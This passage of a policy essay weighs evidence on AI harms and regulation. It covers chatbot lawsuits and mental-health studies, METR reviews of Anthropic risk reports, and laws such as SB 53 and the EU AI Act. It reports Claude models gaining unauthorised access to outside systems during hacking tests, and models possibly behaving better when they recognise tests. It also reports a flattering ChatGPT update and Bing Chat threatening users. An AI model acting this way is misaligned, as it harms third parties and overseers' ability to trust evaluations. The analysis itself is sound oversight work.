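The lawsuits concern individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed in November. The mother of a 14-year-old in Florida had sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

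A settlement leaves the cause of a death undecided, and even a verdict would concern only one person. But the lawsuits have revealed the conversations themselves, which surveys cannot do. The two sides in the Raine case disagree more about the cause of Adam Raine's death than about the transcripts. If he was already in danger, ChatGPT cannot have been the only cause, but it may still have made his death more likely.

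The research published in 2026 has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Roy Perlis of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed about 21,000 American adults and reported in *JAMA Network Open* in January that people who used generative AI daily had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Before adjustment for factors such as age, an odds ratio is the same in both directions, so if daily users have 30 percent higher odds of being depressed, depressed people also have 30 percent higher odds of being daily users. A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether the depression or the AI use came first.

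Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have done harm, mostly by reinforcing delusions. They probably missed many cases, since a doctor has to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. Police undercount phones in crashes for much the same reason. On the other hand, a person who is becoming psychotic may well talk to a chatbot about it, and some of these patients would have got worse anyway.

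To separate cause from selection, researchers need a change that affects all of a chatbot's users at once, as cheap evening calls affected American drivers. OpenAI made such a change in late April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It withdrew the update within days. If flattery pushes people into crisis, the signs of crisis that OpenAI monitors should have become more common that week and then less common. A few days may be too short for much harm to develop, but longer-lasting changes to a chatbot's manner would allow the same test. OpenAI has the records researchers would need.

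Chatbots have plausibly made some vulnerable people worse, but nobody has good evidence about how many, or about whether chatbots help more people than they harm.

### Models that act against their developers' intentions

Developers train a model to behave as they want, but they cannot simply inspect it to see what the training produced. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend is called misaligned. Misalignment becomes more worrying as companies let models work as agents, which write code and operate computers with little supervision. A misaligned agent could sabotage research, hide what it had done or evade the people meant to control it.

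Real incidents have occurred, though what they prove is disputed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that an outside partner had built. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

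Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January 2026, turned up in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. The second search was much better than the first, but it relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others, and finding four known cases again is an easier test than finding cases of an unfamiliar kind.

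Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, at first blamed the configuration error and denied that the incidents were a sign of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but whether it explains the rest of their behaviour depends on each transcript. If a model's reasoning shows that it mistook a real system for a practice target, it was doing roughly what the testers had asked. If it recognised that the system was real and carried on, correcting the test settings would not fix the problem.

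Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the period to 15 July, put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely. It claims only that its defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

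The report also lists ways this could be wrong. Models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes, their abilities might change suddenly as the company builds larger models, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. The last of these undermines much of the other evidence, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

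METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would assume.

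Even where people agree that the risk is low, it matters why. If the risk is low because a model has good aims, it may stay low for a more capable model with the same training. If it is low because the model cannot yet do great damage, that reassurance will stop holding at some point, and nobody knows when. This second argument resembles the one that a phone is too weak to heat the brain, except that regulators cap a phone's power while AI companies are working to make their models more capable.

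Some people at Anthropic have a similar view of the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher there posting as evhub (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. These views are consistent because the tests and training that work on today's models may not work on models that can outwit their testers.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had made the same kind of assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year, before the October verdict. METR rated the risk as very low but not negligible, although some of the supporting claims were weak. It was confident partly because people had already been using the model for weeks without a serious incident.

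In May METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, about whether models could take over scientific research and development. It again accepted the conclusion, that the risk was very low, but rejected the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions crude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

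Anthropic's conclusions may well have been right both times, but part of the reassurance came only after the model was in use. Learning from use is acceptable for harms that start small and appear early, but it would be a poor way to learn about a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious damage.

METR has since been given much more material to review. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

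Access has come with conditions. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but it neither did so nor cut anything. The companies that helped pay for Interphone had no such power. In November Anthropic used its right to make cuts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. That is a legitimate worry in a competitive industry. But METR also says that much of the missing evidence could be read in several ways, and other scientists cannot check which reading is right.

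## How much evidence to require before regulating AI

Governments that want to regulate frontier AI have limited evidence to work with. The trials are small, the lawsuits concern individual people, and companies keep some of the most informative results to themselves. Officials can demand better proof first or act on what they have. The argument over which is wiser intensified in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm.

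### Waiting for demonstrated harm

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes three statements about evidence and AI regulation in order to disagree with them. Newsom wrote that any approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

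The best reason for waiting is that a regulation aimed at a harm that lawmakers have only guessed at may miss the real one. The regulation's burdens begin at once, while its benefits remain uncertain, and legislators seldom repeal laws. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures.

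Requiring demonstrated harm before regulating is sensible for harms that start small, but it fails when the first clear demonstration is a disaster. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The requirement also favours companies that avoid looking for harms, because they will have nothing to report.

In 2024 seventeen researchers took a more moderate position, asking for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. This would allow cheaper and more easily reversed measures on weaker evidence.

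### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and nobody could force it to. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers they discover, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury.

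Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

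"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 regulatory goals that would help produce evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up institutes to study the risks, and developers would register their frontier models, assess the risks, pay for independent assessments, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. Other goals include protection for whistleblowers and labels on AI-generated content. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

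Critics might say that such rules are burdensome and will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if disclosure leads to stricter laws, it will be because the information persuaded people. The first answer is weaker than the second. A company that tests its models voluntarily can stop when testing becomes inconvenient, so a legal duty would still add a burden. Process rules can also leave a regulator with many reports that nobody has the skill to check.

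The California government later accepted much of this. After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise him. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harm. They called their approach "trust but verify" and recommended transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events.

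Fei-Fei Li, one of the three academics Newsom had asked, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of their report, had both signed the moderate article of 2024. Casper and colleagues had criticised that article for not listing the company ties of five of its authors, including Li. The criticism was fair, but the California recommendations do not look like an attempt to delay regulation. Li and Bommasani had demanded strong proof for heavy regulation, but they were willing to support light regulation that produces proof.

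Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so policymakers risk either adopting harmful measures by acting early or leaving society exposed by waiting. Part of the delay is scientific, because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. There is also a commercial cause, which a disclosure law might remove but better science won't, because developers know things about their models that outsiders don't.

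A United Nations scientific panel described the same dilemma in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so this is not quite independent confirmation, but many other researchers agree on the remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, includes a request that policymakers establish reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

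### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also want governments to collect more evidence, but they oppose most restrictions on AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they doubt that experts will ever agree on the risk of catastrophe, because the two sides have different worldviews. They advise governments to choose policies that help whichever side is right, such as research funding, transparency requirements and early warning systems.

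Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal is resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage when something goes wrong. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps against biological attacks whether or not the attacker has used a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They expect nonproliferation to fail because the techniques are widely known and freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

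They restated the case in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification than other policies because it restricts people before anyone has shown harm. In their view, the justification should be stronger still if the burden falls on toolmakers rather than on the people who misuse the tools, or if a government bypasses its normal procedures.

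Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience is hard to achieve in practice because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. The American government has done little of this, so resilience is still mostly a plan. Some defences also take longer than a few months to build. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that using AI to find software flaws protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. A delay of a few months could therefore be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think testing before release, done well, could give defenders time.

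A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument also does not apply to laws on harms that have already appeared, such as deepfakes.

### Which history to learn from

Each side has picked historical cases that suit it. Casper and colleagues cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded more research in order to put off regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former research chief at British American Tobacco, who later said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also print statements from 1965 on tobacco, 1990 on climate change and 2024 on AI, and invite readers to guess which is which.

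The statements do sound alike, but an honest person with weak evidence would use the same words as a dishonest person with strong evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The tobacco case therefore shows companies denying good evidence, but it doesn't show that governments should act when the evidence is poor.

The regulation of ozone-depleting gases is a better precedent for acting on a prediction. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory, and manufacturers had other ways to make a spray can work. Researchers have no comparable theory that predicts what a larger AI model will do.

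The California group drew on tobacco, energy and the early internet. The energy example supports the group's view that simulation counts as evidence, because Exxon's own scientists had projected global warming fairly accurately by the early 1980s. But those scientists, like the ones who studied ozone, were working from well-understood physics. Early design choices for the internet proved hard to undo, which is a reason both to consider safety early and to be careful about early regulation.

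Narayanan and Kapoor prefer encryption as a precedent. The American government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s because criminals might use it, then eased the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a fair warning that restrictions can hold back useful technology. But the government could relax its rules on encryption once it saw that the fears were exaggerated, whereas it could not have reversed a catastrophe.

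Choosing single cases cannot show how often precaution goes wrong. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, tried to count. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, and confirmed only four:

- the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
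- official reluctance to let companies irradiate food
- a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. In another third, including mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, or cases where the critics had overlooked some other danger.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and the fear of them misplaced. Their count does show that critics of regulation had used the label "false alarm" carelessly. But they started from a list of complaints rather than a list of precautions, so they can't show how often precautions prove needless. Their definition is also strict, since it requires that authorities took regulatory action and that scientists later became highly confident that the original risk was absent. Such confidence is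 hard to reach. If every undecided case proved harmless, false alarms could make up more than a third of the list.

### A formula for deciding

Economists would instead ask whether the probability of the harm, times its size, times the share of it that the regulation prevents, exceeds the regulation's cost. Dividing the cost by the size of the harm and the share prevented gives the probability above which the regulation is worth having. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary harms, with invented numbers.

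| | Small, reversible harm | Vast, irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without regulation | 50% | 1% |
| Size of the harm | $200 million | $10 trillion |
| Share that regulation prevents | 40% | 10% |
| Expected saving | $40 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of regulation | $60 million | $5 billion |
| Probability at which regulation pays | 75% | 0.5% |

The regulator should not act against the small harm, even though it is as likely as not to happen, but should act against the vast one, even though it will probably never happen. On this view, the correct standard of proof for AI depends on how much is at stake and on the cost and effectiveness of the regulation.

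The philosopher Huw Price also argues, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions, and emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price thinks the burden of proof on AI should likewise fall on those who dismiss the danger. He suggests the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to humanity.

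A one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, near the value American agencies use, removing that risk would be worth $8 billion. Airlines learned their accident rate from millions of flights, but nobody can tell whether a risk from AI is one in 10 million or one in 10 billion. At one in 10 billion, removing it would be worth only $8 million. Investigating a possible catastrophe is cheap, and Price's principle is a convincing reason to do it. It is a weaker reason for an expensive restriction, because people can imagine any number of improbable disasters, including some that a restriction might cause.

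### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a regulator must decide today, but often it can pay for research first. Suppose that a $5 million study would settle whether the small harm is real, and that waiting for the result would cause no damage. There is a 50% chance that the harm is real, in which case a regulation costing $60 million saves $80 million. Regulating only if the study confirms the harm therefore has an expected gain of $5 million after paying for the study. This is better than doing nothing, which gains nothing, or regulating at once, which loses $20 million on average.

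Waiting can be better even when the possible harm is vast. Regulating at once has an expected net value of $5 billion. If research could show in time whether the regulation was needed, the government would pay for it only in the one case in a hundred where it was, and the expected net value would be almost $10 billion. Waiting loses this advantage if a real catastrophe would have about an even chance of happening before the research was finished. The timing of the harm therefore matters as much as its size, and the size alone does not justify regulating at once.

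In 1976, American officials had to decide whether to vaccinate the public against a new flu strain that had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Hansen and Tickner recount that a member of the official vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would take too long, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks. The government vaccinated 40 million people, no epidemic came, and the programme caused some deaths. Storing the vaccine would have been the right decision that year, though the worry about slow distribution was reasonable.

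Governments can stockpile a vaccine only if somebody has already made it. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly argues that the institutions to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so a state that waits for the technology before it starts hiring and training people will be too late.

The formula also needs a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has a sound one for AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He would break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each from related events, and multiply the probabilities. The steps are that developers build an AI more capable than people, it pursues the wrong aims, and it destroys or displaces humanity.

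If each of the three steps has a chance between 10 and 50 percent, multiplying them gives anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. The table's threshold for vast harm, 0.5 percent, falls inside that range, so the formula doesn't settle whether the threshold is met. Tokson also says that most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. In the survey itself, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents did so, depending on the wording of the question.

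Where probabilities are this vague, Tokson recommends choosing the policy with the best worst case, an approach called maximin. He thinks this favours regulating AI. That holds only if the worst outcome of regulating is better than the worst outcome of not regulating, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They fear that keeping AI in few hands would concentrate power and leave society depending on a single barrier that might fail. If they are right, the policy could increase harm, in which case even a high probability of harm would not justify it.

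The formula also doesn't account for who bears the burden of a restriction. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons blocked legitimate researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle, applied consistently, would invalidate many existing laws. He is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower demand, that a government justify its restrictions to people who don't share its fears, is reasonable.

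### Laws that now compel evidence

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to the bill he had vetoed, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers but does not require an independent audit.

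The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio's group, dates the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

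Both reporting duties leave out some incidents that have not caused harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The European definition of a serious incident also centres on harm that has already happened. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and did no lasting damage, the incident might not have to be reported under either.

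LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises this worry about a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The institute says that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events and that the Act's reporting duty has key limitations. It urges officials to interpret the Act according to its purpose, so that similar incidents don't go unreported. Near misses are the most useful evidence about a rare disaster, as airlines have long recognised, so a law that collects reports only of completed harms repeats the mistake of waiting for demonstrated harm.

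Britain has a respected AI Security Institute but no law that compels developers to cooperate with it. The Commons committee found that developers do not have to report incidents or show that a model is safe before releasing it, and that the government cannot halt a release. The committee wants legislation on all three. Such laws would still not cover most of the leading developers, which are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

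Bengio and colleagues consider the new transparency and reporting systems too recent to judge. A good test will be whether a disclosure changes what a regulator does.

### Who brings the evidence

American agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before they make a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

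Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil-society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent these businesses, cited about 70 percent more sources than their members did, and more than three times as many legal sources.

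Tran and colleagues see a conflict between these results and the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They have a point, but a citation count doesn't measure quality or influence. A company that cites nothing could still supply the most valuable evidence in the file by describing its own test results. The extraction was also imperfect, because in a sample that the researchers checked, about a fifth of the items the language model picked out did not match their own reading.

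Comments of every kind often cited the commenter's own work. About half of the business comments did so, and 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. About 42 percent of the cited research articles were preprints, which no journal had yet reviewed. Requiring peer-reviewed evidence would therefore exclude much of the research regulators now receive, especially the newest.

### Warning the public

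Evidence of AI risk reaches the public partly as warnings, and critics worry that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price objected that societies can attend to both. An experiment can test whether such warnings do distract people.

In three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines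 they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

The first result resembles that of the phone experiments, in which advice about a danger tended to make it seem greater. But the effect of reading a few headlines may fade, and may differ from that of an official warning. The headline experiments also measured concern, and people can be concerned about several dangers at once. Legislators have limited time, so a hearing on extinction may still displace one on deepfakes.
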